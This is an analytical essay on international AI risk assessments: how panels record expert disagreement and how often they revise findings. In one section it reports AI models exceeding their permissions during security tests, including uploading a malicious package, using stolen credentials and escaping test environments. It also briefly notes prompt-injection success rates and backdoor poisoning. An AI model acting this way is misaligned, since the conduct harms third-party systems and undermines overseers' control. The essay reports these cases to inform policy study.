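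On balance, severity is a good reason to include unlikely catastrophes in an assessment, provided that the assessment explains the mechanism and how weak the evidence is. Severity does not determine how much space the subject should get, or justify leaving out people whom AI is already harming. The 2025 Report covered both catastrophic risks and present harms and comes closest to addressing the two arguments, although its main drawback was its length.

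### The incidents of 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic analysed four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

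Anthropic found that the models acted recklessly and tended to mistake real surroundings for simulated ones, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents were not cases of loss of control in Bengio's sense, and they give little support to the idea of machines with secret plans. In 2016, the first AI100 panel was reassured by the absence of machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals". The incidents weaken that reassurance, because the models did serious harm without such goals. They also support the 2026 Report's emphasis on deployment, since the models were running without their usual safeguards and had access that nobody had meant to give them.

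Some incidents that summer had causes other than a faulty connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and saw it take unauthorised actions.

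The timing of the fourth Claude incident illustrates the evidence dilemma. It took place in January 2026, shortly before a report by Bengio and colleagues described sustained autonomous operation as not yet feasible. The runs that Anthropic analysed lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The company did not discover the incident until August, and its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment of this severity.

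## How disagreement among experts is recorded

Experts' views on loss of control range from "implausible" to "likely", so anyone assessing the risk also has to describe how experts disagree. Since 2009, conveners have tried leaving that description to the chairs, removing contested claims by vote, recording the disagreement in the report, and counting opinions in surveys.

### Summary by the chairs

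Horvitz and Selman used phrases such as "overall skeptical", "shared sense" and "some panelists" to report what 25 people thought in 2009, and attached no numbers to these phrases.

The 2009 AAAI panel's report describes "overall" skepticism about an intelligence explosion, which could mean that 24 members dismissed the idea and one took it seriously, that the panel split 15 to 10, or that all 25 had mild doubts. The difference matters because one subgroup wanted to tell the public how comfortable scientists were, which would have been fair if the split was 24 to 1 but misleading if it was 15 to 10.

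The 2009 AAAI panel's report indicates a minority view only by the phrase "some panelists", which is hard to interpret. The chairs used it for members who wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Those members may have thought the idea too vague to take seriously, or serious enough to study properly. The chairs also wrote that "some panelists" believed non-experts felt a sense of urgency, a belief that few other panelists are likely to have disputed. The phrase may therefore mean only that some members raised a point, not that others opposed it.

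A summary of this kind is quick to write and lets members speak freely, since outsiders never learn who argued what. But the chairs could have reported how many members held each view without naming them, and members could still have spoken freely.

### Voting out contested claims

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), small groups at the 2017 Asilomar conference improved the wording of the draft principles, added several more and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

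The threshold is much more informative than "overall", but it applied to each principle separately. If 10 per cent of participants had rejected each of the 23 principles, there would have been an average of 2.3 rejections per person. Everyone at the conference could have objected to at least two principles, leaving nobody who endorsed the whole list. The real overlap in support was probably far greater, but the institute's account does not give the number of people who supported all 23.

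The account also leaves out the proposals that failed, so a principle with 85 per cent support would have disappeared from the record just as one with 20 per cent would. The failed proposals might have been the most useful part of the exercise for policymakers, because they would have shown where the field was divided and how deeply. The choice between competing versions probably also favoured vague wording, since people have more to object to in a specific commitment.

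One principle that passed, "Capability Caution", states that because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with this one as a matter of scientific method. But he was bothered by what he saw as its implication that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, which he thought was a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. The vote would not have shown this difference between them.

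The 90 per cent figure also covers only the people who attended, and a different group might have reached near-unanimous agreement on a different set of views. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) classes the Asilomar Principles among the "industry-driven" principles of the past decade.

### Printed dissent

Under the UK government's rules of February 2024, writers of the International AI Safety Report must state clearly where experts agree, acknowledge "where and why" the wider expert community disagrees, and present the debate objectively. At Asilomar, by contrast, disagreement was a reason to drop a claim.

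Members of the Expert Advisory Panel who still disagree with a near-final version can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. The rules do not provide this option for the senior advisers or the writers.

In the Interim Report, Bengio included a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, one of the panel's 32 members. In the first, he objected that the report's tone was excessively negative. He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

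In the second, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects information, education and democracy, and to cover regulatory as well as technical approaches. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments done before an AI system is deployed, and called the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

Seoighe objected to the report's tone and scope, but did not dispute any scientific finding. A government nominee can legitimately raise such objections, but they do not help a reader judge whether a particular risk is real.

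The contents page of the 2025 Report lists no section for differing views, although Seoighe was still on the panel. By then Bengio had added a warning that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and a reminder that the decisions of societies and governments will determine what happens. This fits Seoighe's first objection, but there is no evidence that it was a response to him. The lack of a dissent section is also hard to interpret, because the members may have been satisfied, settled their differences in private comments, or decided that a public objection was not worth the trouble.

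In both editions, the contributors as a group state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They do not list the questions there or say who holds which view. The senior advisers in 2025 included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who almost certainly disagreed about catastrophic risk, but under the rules they had no place to explain how. The procedure therefore recorded an Irish official's opinion of the tone but not the disagreements among the scientists that would probably have been most instructive.

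### Three camps on loss of control

The 2025 Report is better on disagreement in the wider field. Bengio explains that experts disagree about the pace of progress because they have different views of "scaling", the practice of training models with ever more data and computing power. Some expect scaling to overcome remaining weaknesses, such as unreliability on long computer tasks, while others doubt that it will. This explanation meets the requirement to say why experts disagree, and readers can tell from it which evidence to watch for.

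The passage on loss of control also begins with a reason for the disagreement, which is that evidence on AI systems' future capabilities and behaviour is mixed. Bengio then divides experts into three camps, who see loss of control in the next several years as implausible, as likely, or as a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. He does not say how large the camps are or who belongs to them, and he cites no source for the division, although many of the surrounding paragraphs have several references.

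The boundaries between the camps are also unclear. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent could belong to the first camp or the third, depending on what "implausible" means. Only the third camp's view includes a reason, the severity of the outcome, which makes it look like the sensible middle position. But the camps are not divided over severity. Someone in the first camp may fully accept that losing control would be terrible and still think it will not happen.

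The key findings at the front of the report divide experts differently, into those who think that risks such as AI-enabled attacks, large-scale effects on jobs and loss of control are decades away, and those who think that AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. They omit the view that loss of control will never happen. A minister who read only the key findings would conclude that experts agreed the risk was real and disagreed only about when it would arise.

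When Bengio explains where the concern about loss of control comes from, he mentions three pioneers of computing who shared it, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, but he names no sceptics there. Naming some would have helped, because readers could easily conclude that the worried experts were more distinguished than the sceptics, and the report gives no evidence for that.

### The UN Panel's formula

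The General Assembly gave the UN Panel a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreements. In their disclaimer, the panel's 40 members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, where "unilateral" was presumably meant to be "unanimous".

The UN Panel's members agreed broadly with their report as a whole, without having to endorse every point. This is realistic for 40 people writing a report in three months, and it prevents a single member from blocking a finding. But it gives readers less information than the Asilomar vote, in which each principle had at least 90 per cent support. Any given sentence in the UN Panel's report might have had the support of all 40 members or of far fewer. If a journalist asks a member about an awkward finding, the member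 can also reply that they did not endorse it.

This wording matters most for the panel's strongest claims, such as its warning about catastrophic outcomes, because readers cannot tell whether members disputed them. With only 40 members, the panel could have voted anonymously on each main finding and printed the result beside it.

### Counting opinions

Surveys can provide such numbers for the wider field. In the best-known survey, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in journals answered questions in 2023 about the future of AI. The resulting figure of a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity made headlines the following January. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the survey as the biggest of its kind up to then, and suggested that its results may have been skewed towards alarm.

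*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the survey, which was run by an organisation that focuses on existential risk, for asking researchers the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The paper argues that this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

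O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed researchers in June and July 2024 with an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9, misinformation with 8.8 and effects on jobs with 7.1. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology, and they cite the 3 per cent figure to counter the emphasis on speculative risks.

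The 5 per cent and the 3 per cent are compatible because they come from different questions. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Asking only for each person's greatest worry also leaves their other worries unrecorded. The 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4 per cent, and some of the people in it may have had catastrophe in mind. Combining the two categories would give 7 per cent, or less if some answers were counted in both.

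Differing definitions also make it hard to tell whether experts disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for his respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Someone could reasonably expect AI that meets the second definition within a few years and AI that meets the first much later. Two surveys using these definitions could therefore report different dates even if their respondents agreed.

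### Who answers

The other main problem is selection bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI-related preprints. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited.

If 10 per cent of all AI researchers worried most about extinction, but were only a quarter as likely as their colleagues to answer, the survey would put the figure at just under 3 per cent. Nothing suggests that this happened, and these researchers could equally have been more likely to answer. But a sample of 4,260 does not protect against such bias, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

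A survey with a high response rate can still be unrepresentative. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 51 of 92 invited experts responded (55 per cent). But the researchers had chosen those 92 from AI companies, universities and civil society, so the result depended heavily on whom they invited.

People's beliefs can also determine which group they belong to. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, and that those who worry mainly about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists. A poll of safety leaders will therefore find considerable concern about catastrophe regardless of the evidence. The bias probably runs the other way among AI researchers in general, since people who think AI does more harm than good have a reason to choose another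 career. In the London survey, only 9 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

### The 2025 AAAI panel

For its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) combined a panel with a survey of its community. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, picked 24 researchers, who worked with her on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025. At least six of them, including Horvitz and Selman, had been on the 2009 panel. Each of the 17 chapters ends with a summary of the survey answers on its subject, so readers can compare the panel's opinion with that of other researchers, which they could not do in 2009.

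The poll had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. The introduction gives these figures but not the number of people AAAI invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate from it. Only a modest share of respondents can have worked for the companies that build the most advanced models, whose employees know most about unreleased systems.

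Respondents also chose which subjects to answer questions on. Only 31 per cent, or about 147 people, answered those on embodied AI, which studies intelligence in robots and other systems with bodies. Three quarters of them, about 110 people or 23 per cent of the whole sample, agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter, warned readers to keep this self-selection bias in mind.

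Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and this result attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* extended the result to AI researchers in general and narrowed "current AI approaches" to language models. The answers are now at least 20 months old, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

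The chapter on reasoning records a disagreement between the panel and its own community. Only 37.4 per cent of those who answered thought that a process needed guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning. The chapter's three chairs responded that the field might need to communicate the success of formal methods better, thereby attributing the disagreement to respondents' lack of knowledge. They may be right, but because they printed the figure, readers can also conclude that the panel put too much weight on an older style of AI.

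The table shows how much the surveys' results depend on what they asked.

| Survey | Answers | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of conference and journal authors | 2,778 | How probable is human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI? | 5 per cent in the headlines |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 to this question | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3 per cent named existential risk |
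| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 | How do you see AI's risks and benefits? | 40.9 per cent saw both as high |
| AAAI, published in 2025 | 475 in the whole poll | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely |

In a survey of AI scientists with a response rate of 8 per cent, Bao and colleagues found that the largest group saw both high risks and high benefits. Dividing experts into optimists and pessimists obscures this group, because its members could appear on either side of a debate.

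### Does "experts disagree" mislead?

Critics object that the phrase "some experts think so and others do not" gives unequal camps equal weight. If 95 researchers reject a claim and five accept it, the phrase is true but deceptive, and it rewards minorities for being vocal. The 2025 Report is open to the same objection because it describes three camps without saying how large each one is, and readers will tend to imagine that they are similar in size.

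The usual objection to counting expert opinions is that one sound experiment can refute a thousand of them. The opinions may also not be independent of each other. In the AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell write that AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after over-promising led to several "winters", periods of disappointment in AI, and that philosophers took over the subject instead. If so, a low count of AI researchers who worry about extinction may partly reflect a professional habit. Conitzer and Russell also think that even five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with plain English instructions, which developers now do.

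The reply is right about what makes a claim true, but it does not help a minister who cannot evaluate the experiments and has to rely on experts. For such a reader, the distribution of opinion is weak evidence, though it is stronger when the experts have relevant knowledge and formed their views independently. If the numbers are left out, readers can still weigh the camps by size, but they have to guess the sizes.

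Some decisions do not depend on how many experts take each side in the dispute about catastrophe. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they were more optimistic about the technology than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. In the AAAI poll, 77 per cent of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. A report that describes only the dispute about catastrophe may hide such agreement.

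The best record would give each side's reasons and, where possible, the number of experts who held each view, along with the exact question they were asked. Existing surveys could not have supplied that number for Bengio's passage, because they asked about extinction at some point rather than loss of control within several years. But he could have polled the report's 96 contributors anonymously. Although the results would have covered only people whom he and the governments had chosen, readers would have learned how many contributors were among the "some" who thought loss of control likely.

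## How quickly findings are renewed

Experts change their minds as AI improves, so records of their views go out of date, as do the findings they were judging. The conveners planned for this differently. AAAI published a single report in 2009, AI100 publishes one every five years, and Bengio's teams now publish yearly editions, with short reports called Key Updates in between.

| Document | Published | Time since the previous one in its series |
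|---|---|---|
| Interim report of the 2009 panel | August 2009 | – |
| AI100, first report | 1 September 2016 | – |
| AI100, second report | 2021 | 5 years |
| AI100, third report | 10 November 2026 | 5 years |
| Asilomar Principles | January 2017 | – |
| Interim Report | May 2024 | – |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | 8 months |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 259 days |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 41 days |
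| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | 70 days |
| UN Panel, preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | – |
| UN Panel, brief on the OpenAI incident | 21 September 2026 | 82 days |

Since 2023, diplomatic meetings have influenced when these reports are published at least as much as developments in AI have. Every edition of Bengio's report came out shortly before an intergovernmental meeting, as did the UN Panel's report. Publishing before a summit gives a report an audience, but AI companies do not time their model releases around these meetings.

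### The final report of the 2009 panel

AAAI very probably never published a final report from its 2009 panel. In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the final report "has not yet been issued". The book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted their text in 2012, still as an interim report and still with that sentence, though the editors may simply have copied the old wording. Horvitz did not mention a final report in 2014, when he described how the panel had led to AI100. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) referred readers who wanted the panel's findings to AAAI's web page, which offers only the interim report and some slides. Grosz and Stone had both been on the panel and would probably have known of any later report.

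The chairs' 2009 wording of the panel's scepticism about loss of control therefore remained unchanged. The 2012 book added comments by two outsiders, though. Itamar Arel thought the report reflected disappointment that AI had not yet had its expected breakthrough. He warned that a breakthrough might come in the fairly near future, and that dismissing human-level AI could prove a historic mistake. If he was right about the source of the panel's scepticism, faster progress was a reason to reconvene the panel. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge mostly noted points where he agreed with the panel.

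The Asilomar Principles needed less updating because they contain few facts. "Capability Caution", for example, includes no date or test score that a new model could make out of date. A signed text is also awkward to revise, because the organisers would have to ask thousands of signatories whether they still agreed with it.

### Five years between reports

According to Grosz and Stone, AI100's standing committee expected to have several years after the December 2014 launch to choose a topic and recruit a panel. Within months, AI was entering daily life so quickly that the committee shortened the schedule. The panel drafted sections of its report in one day at a conference in February 2016 and published the report that September.

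Because of the haste, the panel came from fewer countries and disciplines than the committee wanted. The committee also limited the study to North American cities, partly because it had no time to consider how much cities differ around the world.

Even so, parts of the work became outdated quickly. In 2018, Grosz and Stone wrote that a "general purpose AI" capability, one that could make any device more intelligent, "remains science fiction". Less than six years later, general-purpose AI was the subject of Bengio's Interim Report. Grosz and Stone's definition is more demanding than the report's, but a policymaker who relied on their article in 2022 would have been badly prepared for 2023.

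Horvitz had foreseen that five years might sometimes be too long between reports, and his plan let the standing committee call special studies in between. AI100 also started the AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI research, performance and social effects. The index is now a separate project at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), whose *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition. It provides recent figures, such as investment totals and test scores, but readers still need a panel's judgement on how worried to be.

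The third AI100 panel, 12 people led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). In the last of its 12 main conclusions, listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel says that even five years earlier, few people had predicted the state of AI, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues.

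A slow cycle does make it easier to check old predictions. The 2026 panel answered 12 standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with its predecessor's assessments. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announces a talk in which Wooldridge would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. Five years is long enough for many forecasts to fail visibly, and the standing questions make it harder for a new panel to avoid the subjects its predecessor got wrong.

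### The cut-off date and o3

The 2025 Report was finished on 5 December 2024, 55 days before it came out. In that time, OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some tests it beat many, but not all, human experts.

Bengio responded with a two-page Chair's note, placed before the key findings. He wrote that one result, on a test of abstract reasoning, was a breakthrough that until recently he and many other experts had thought out of reach. A chart showed o3's scores well above those of earlier models.

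The note changed the report's outlook in two ways. Bengio wrote that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He also drew attention to "inference scaling", or giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem, which seemed to overcome some earlier limitations. Inference scaling makes models more expensive to use, but he pointed to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January, as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down.

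The note did not change the chapters. For example, the report still gave the older o1 model's result for competitive programming. Bengio told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the chapters were written, but he did not say which risk assessments he would now change, or by how much. He had only test results, which gave him little basis for revising the assessments.

This mattered most for loss of control. In the main text, Bengio wrote that AI was unlikely to gain the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid. In the note, he listed loss of control among the risks o3 was relevant to and said progress might be accelerating. Readers had to decide for themselves whether "may accelerate" was close enough to "extremely rapid" to undermine the forecast.

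The note also had a different status from the chapters. It is headed "Chair's note" and written partly in the first person, and the report does not describe other contributors' role in it. It mentions R1, so Bengio was still working on it in the month of publication. A note by one person was probably the only practical way to respond in time, and it was much better than publishing without comment. But the newest and perhaps most important evidence in the report probably received the least review.

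### How much AI changes between reports

The UN Panel's report puts the doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, at four to seven months. This gives a rough idea of how much readers can miss. Le Poidevin, a journalist, described it as a doubling of "task complexity", which is not quite the same, since a long task can be simple.

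If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. For example, if it doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year and so grows eightfold.

| Time between reports | Growth if the length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days (about 1.8 months) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
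| Five years | About 380 times | About 33,000 times |

If AI can complete two-hour tasks when the writers stop work, it can complete tasks of about two and a half hours when the report appears 55 days later, so the report is already slightly out of date. A year after the writers stop, the figure is between 6.6 and 16 hours, or roughly one to two working days. After five years it is between about 760 and 65,000 hours, or from more than four months to more than 30 years of full-time work.

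The last row supports frequent reports more strongly than the first. Over 55 days, the difference between the two doubling times hardly matters, but over five years the faster one gives a result 86 times as large. People writing a five-yearly report therefore cannot usefully predict the situation near the end of those five years, even if they know the current trend fairly well.

These numbers extrapolate one measure, and nobody knows whether the trend will hold for five years. Most reports of the trend also use a lenient standard, the length of task that AI completes half the time. In the First Key Update, Bengio mentions signs of similar rates of improvement in self-driving and in operating a computer by looking at the screen, but the evidence is weaker and AI performs worse at both. An eightfold increase in the length of tasks a model can do also doesn't make it eight times as dangerous.

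Many other findings change much more slowly. Bengio also reported in that update that AI had spread widely in some kinds of office work, especially coding, while overall figures for jobs and wages had changed little. So a chapter on employment may stay useful for a year or more, while one on coding may need revision within months.

### What the Key Updates added

Bengio explained in his introduction to the First Key Update that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, and that significant changes sometimes occurred within weeks. The update covers AI's new capabilities and their effect on several risks. For example, the best models solved about 40 per cent of the problems in a set of real software engineering tasks in late 2024, and over 60 per cent by the time of the update. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 subjects, the best score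 rose from below 5 per cent for models from early 2024 to about 26 per cent by August 2025.

Bengio's Second Key Update covers safeguards, including those against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model input designed to get round its safeguards. Developers reported that such attacks were succeeding less often, but skilled attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. The update also reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

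Policymakers who read these updates had the information several months before the next full edition. But nothing appeared for 259 days after the 2025 Report, and then two updates and a new edition came out within 111 days. The second update was the latest publication in the series for only 70 days. If the organisers had spaced the three documents evenly, one would have appeared about every four months, starting in early June.

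### The costs of speed

Fewer outsiders seem to have reviewed the updates than the 2026 edition. For that edition, Bengio and colleagues list about 70 individual reviewers and nearly 50 companies and civil society groups. The First Key Update lists five people who gave comments and feedback, and the second lists three. Neither lists any companies or civil society groups as reviewers. The senior advisers and government nominees were still involved, and a short document needs less checking than a long one. Still, the first update dealt with biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a mistake could cause serious harm.

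Each update also covered less than a full edition, so only some subjects stayed up to date. The second update left society's ability to withstand harm from AI to the next full edition. Bengio and colleagues then narrowed that edition to emerging risks, so policymakers who wanted a full section on copyright or privacy still had to use the 2025 Report, completed in December 2024.

The schedule also put a heavy load on the writers. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of both updates and the 2026 edition. Everyone in the writing groups for the updates also worked on that edition, nearly all of them as writers. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, only weeks after the previous one came out. Using the same people saves time because they already know the literature, but it gives them fewer chances to step back from their earlier judgements. Most also had posts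 at universities, institutes or companies, so an even faster schedule would probably require full-time staff.

Frequent updates make it hard for readers to follow a finding from one document to the next. In October 2025, Bengio reported that the best systems could complete software tasks that take people over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. Less than four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes. The October figure is for tasks that AI completes half the time, while the February figure is for tasks it can complete "reliably", presumably a stricter standard. A reader who missed this difference might conclude that AI had become much worse.

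The doubling time is just as hard to follow. A rise from 18 minutes to two hours within a year implies a doubling about every four and a half months. In February 2026, the new edition cited a study that put it at seven months, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. In July, the UN Panel gave a range of four to seven months. The figures may differ because AI progress sped up, or because the writers chose different studies, periods or standards of success. Each explanation has different implications for policy.

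Bengio and colleagues included a useful page of key developments since the 2025 Report, but it lists changes in AI and its regulation rather than in their own conclusions. A table marking each of the previous edition's key findings as unchanged, revised or withdrawn would have filled that gap.

### The UN Panel's plan

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to supplement its annual reports with quicker thematic briefs on emerging or fast-moving issues. Its next annual report is meant to inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, about ten months after the first report. Members serve three-year terms, so most should be able to revise their own findings at least once.

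The UN Panel's September brief responded to a single event, the OpenAI incident, while the Key Updates by Bengio's teams reviewed several months of research on a broad subject. Such a brief can reach governments while they are still deciding what to do, but it depends heavily on what the company involved has disclosed, and later investigations may contradict it.

The United Nations also says the panel will update the July report progressively during the year. This could shorten the wait for corrections, but two officials might quote different versions of the same report without realising it. The panel could prevent this by dating every version, keeping the old ones online and listing the findings it changed.

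## Which changes answered earlier weaknesses

The 2009 panel's report had no references, the chairs described no procedure for dissent, and AAAI very probably never published a final version. The International AI Safety Report has more than a thousand references, written rules on dissent and yearly editions. The order of events doesn't show whether the later organisers learned from the earlier panel. They may never have read the 2009 report, or may have taken their methods from another field.

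### A test for calling a change a reaction

A change counts as a "documented" reaction to an earlier weakness if its designers said it was one, it fixes a known fault, and no other cause explains it better.

The verdict is "plausible" if the designers did not say they were responding to the earlier weakness, but they knew the earlier work, the change addresses the weakness, and no other explanation is clearly stronger. It is "unsupported" if another cause explains the change better, or if the only evidence is that the later document improved on the earlier one.

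A statement from a project's designers at least shows that they knew about the weakness. It is imperfect evidence, though, because people who launch a project like to present it as a sensible next step.

### From one panel to a standing study

AI100 is the only later assessment that clearly answered a weakness of the 2009 panel. Horvitz, who had co-chaired the panel, wrote in a 2014 memo that many of the issues it discussed "would not be easy to address in a single setting", and he therefore proposed a standing study. Three of the 18 topics in his memo refer to the panel by name: legal liability for autonomous systems, criminal uses of AI, and ways to keep autonomous systems within safe behaviour.

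Faster progress in AI explains the change less well, because it would have been a reason to convene another panel soon but not to plan a century-long study.

This verdict applies only to the decision to make the study permanent. Horvitz did not criticise the 2009 panel for its missing references, its unexplained reassurance or its vague account of members' disagreements. He promised a public archive of reports, deliberations and related materials, which would have remedied the thin record of 2009. But he described the archive as something to extend and did not say it was meant to fix a shortcoming, so the connection to that earlier weakness is only plausible.

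The choice of Stanford may also have been a response to an earlier weakness. A 2009 subgroup had wanted experts in ethics, psychology and law, and Horvitz praised the university's programmes in all three, among other fields. However, his stated reason for choosing a university was that it would be a stable host. The footnotes in AI100's first report remedied an obvious fault of 2009, but they may not have been a response to it, since academics normally cite their sources and had more literature to cite by 2016.

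### Why views on loss of control changed

The 2009 panel was sceptical about loss of control but gave no grounds for its scepticism, while the 2025 Report has ten pages on the subject. Selman, who co-chaired the panel, reported in his slides that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. On his account, the change was a response to progress in AI rather than a correction of the panel's method.

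Selman thought the main cause was that machine perception had begun to work after more than 50 years of effort. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning, assuming that information about a system's surroundings would come from elsewhere. Robots could not really see or hear, and Selman described even Stanley, Stanford's self-driving car of 2005, as driving "blind". Once systems could recognise objects and speech, researchers could apply the methods they had developed over decades to the real world. Selman thought combining these methods would be a "game changer".

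Selman also credited large commercial investment and the success of neural networks. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but the networks needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He noted that researchers had not predicted this advance, and that many had given up on the approach.

The evidence does not show that the change answered a fault in the panel's method. Researchers took the risk more seriously because AI had improved. Selman described his colleagues' mood without survey data, and his slides cover only the first five years after the panel, but he was well placed to know what its members had thought.

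His account suggests why the missing explanation mattered. If the panel doubted that people could lose control of AI because machines could not yet see or hear, the chairs could have written that down, and readers would have known to revisit the conclusion when machine perception improved.

In 2010 a participant in an online forum, who had just learned of the report, quoted its passage about sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort and complained of finding nothing that justified the position. The complaint was fair, but there is no sign that later assessors took it up. Horvitz didn't mention it in 2014, and Russell and his co-authors presented their research agenda as a continuation of the panel's work, not a correction. There is also no support for linking the complaint to Horvitz's memo, which raised the questions of whether loss of control was possible and how it might happen. A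 dissatisfied reader would have wanted those questions answered, but Selman's explanation accounts for the renewed interest in them without the complaint.

### The climate panel as a model

By 2023, people who wanted an international assessment of AI were taking climate science as their model. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) that governments lacked an independent, expert-led body to tell them what AI could do and what was coming. The article mentions neither of the two reports AI100 had published by then.

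Eight days later, the two men and five co-authors, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published a list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The proposed panel would concentrate on safety and security, leave other issues to other forums and have no power to regulate or make policy. The mandate that the UK government published on 2 November also had a narrow scope and barred policy recommendations. The dates are too close together to show who influenced whom.

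Unlike the British documents, the article also gives a reason for keeping such a body out of policy. Suleyman and Schmidt thought it could avoid conflicts of interest by doing no primary research and making no policy proposals. That was optimistic, because members may still have a stake in which risks a report emphasises. These limits also suited the companies that some of the proposers ran or had run, since the body could describe their products but not restrict them.

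The organisers acknowledged the influence of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In February 2024, the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the report's guiding principles. Bengio (2024), in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, wrote that the report was "inspired by" the IPCC and involved experts from 30 nations. His institute, Mila, repeated the comparison in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025).

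The organisers borrowed the national nominees and the review of existing research, but not line-by-line approval or a defined scale of confidence. Suleyman and Schmidt had also wanted researchers in charge instead of political appointees or diplomats.

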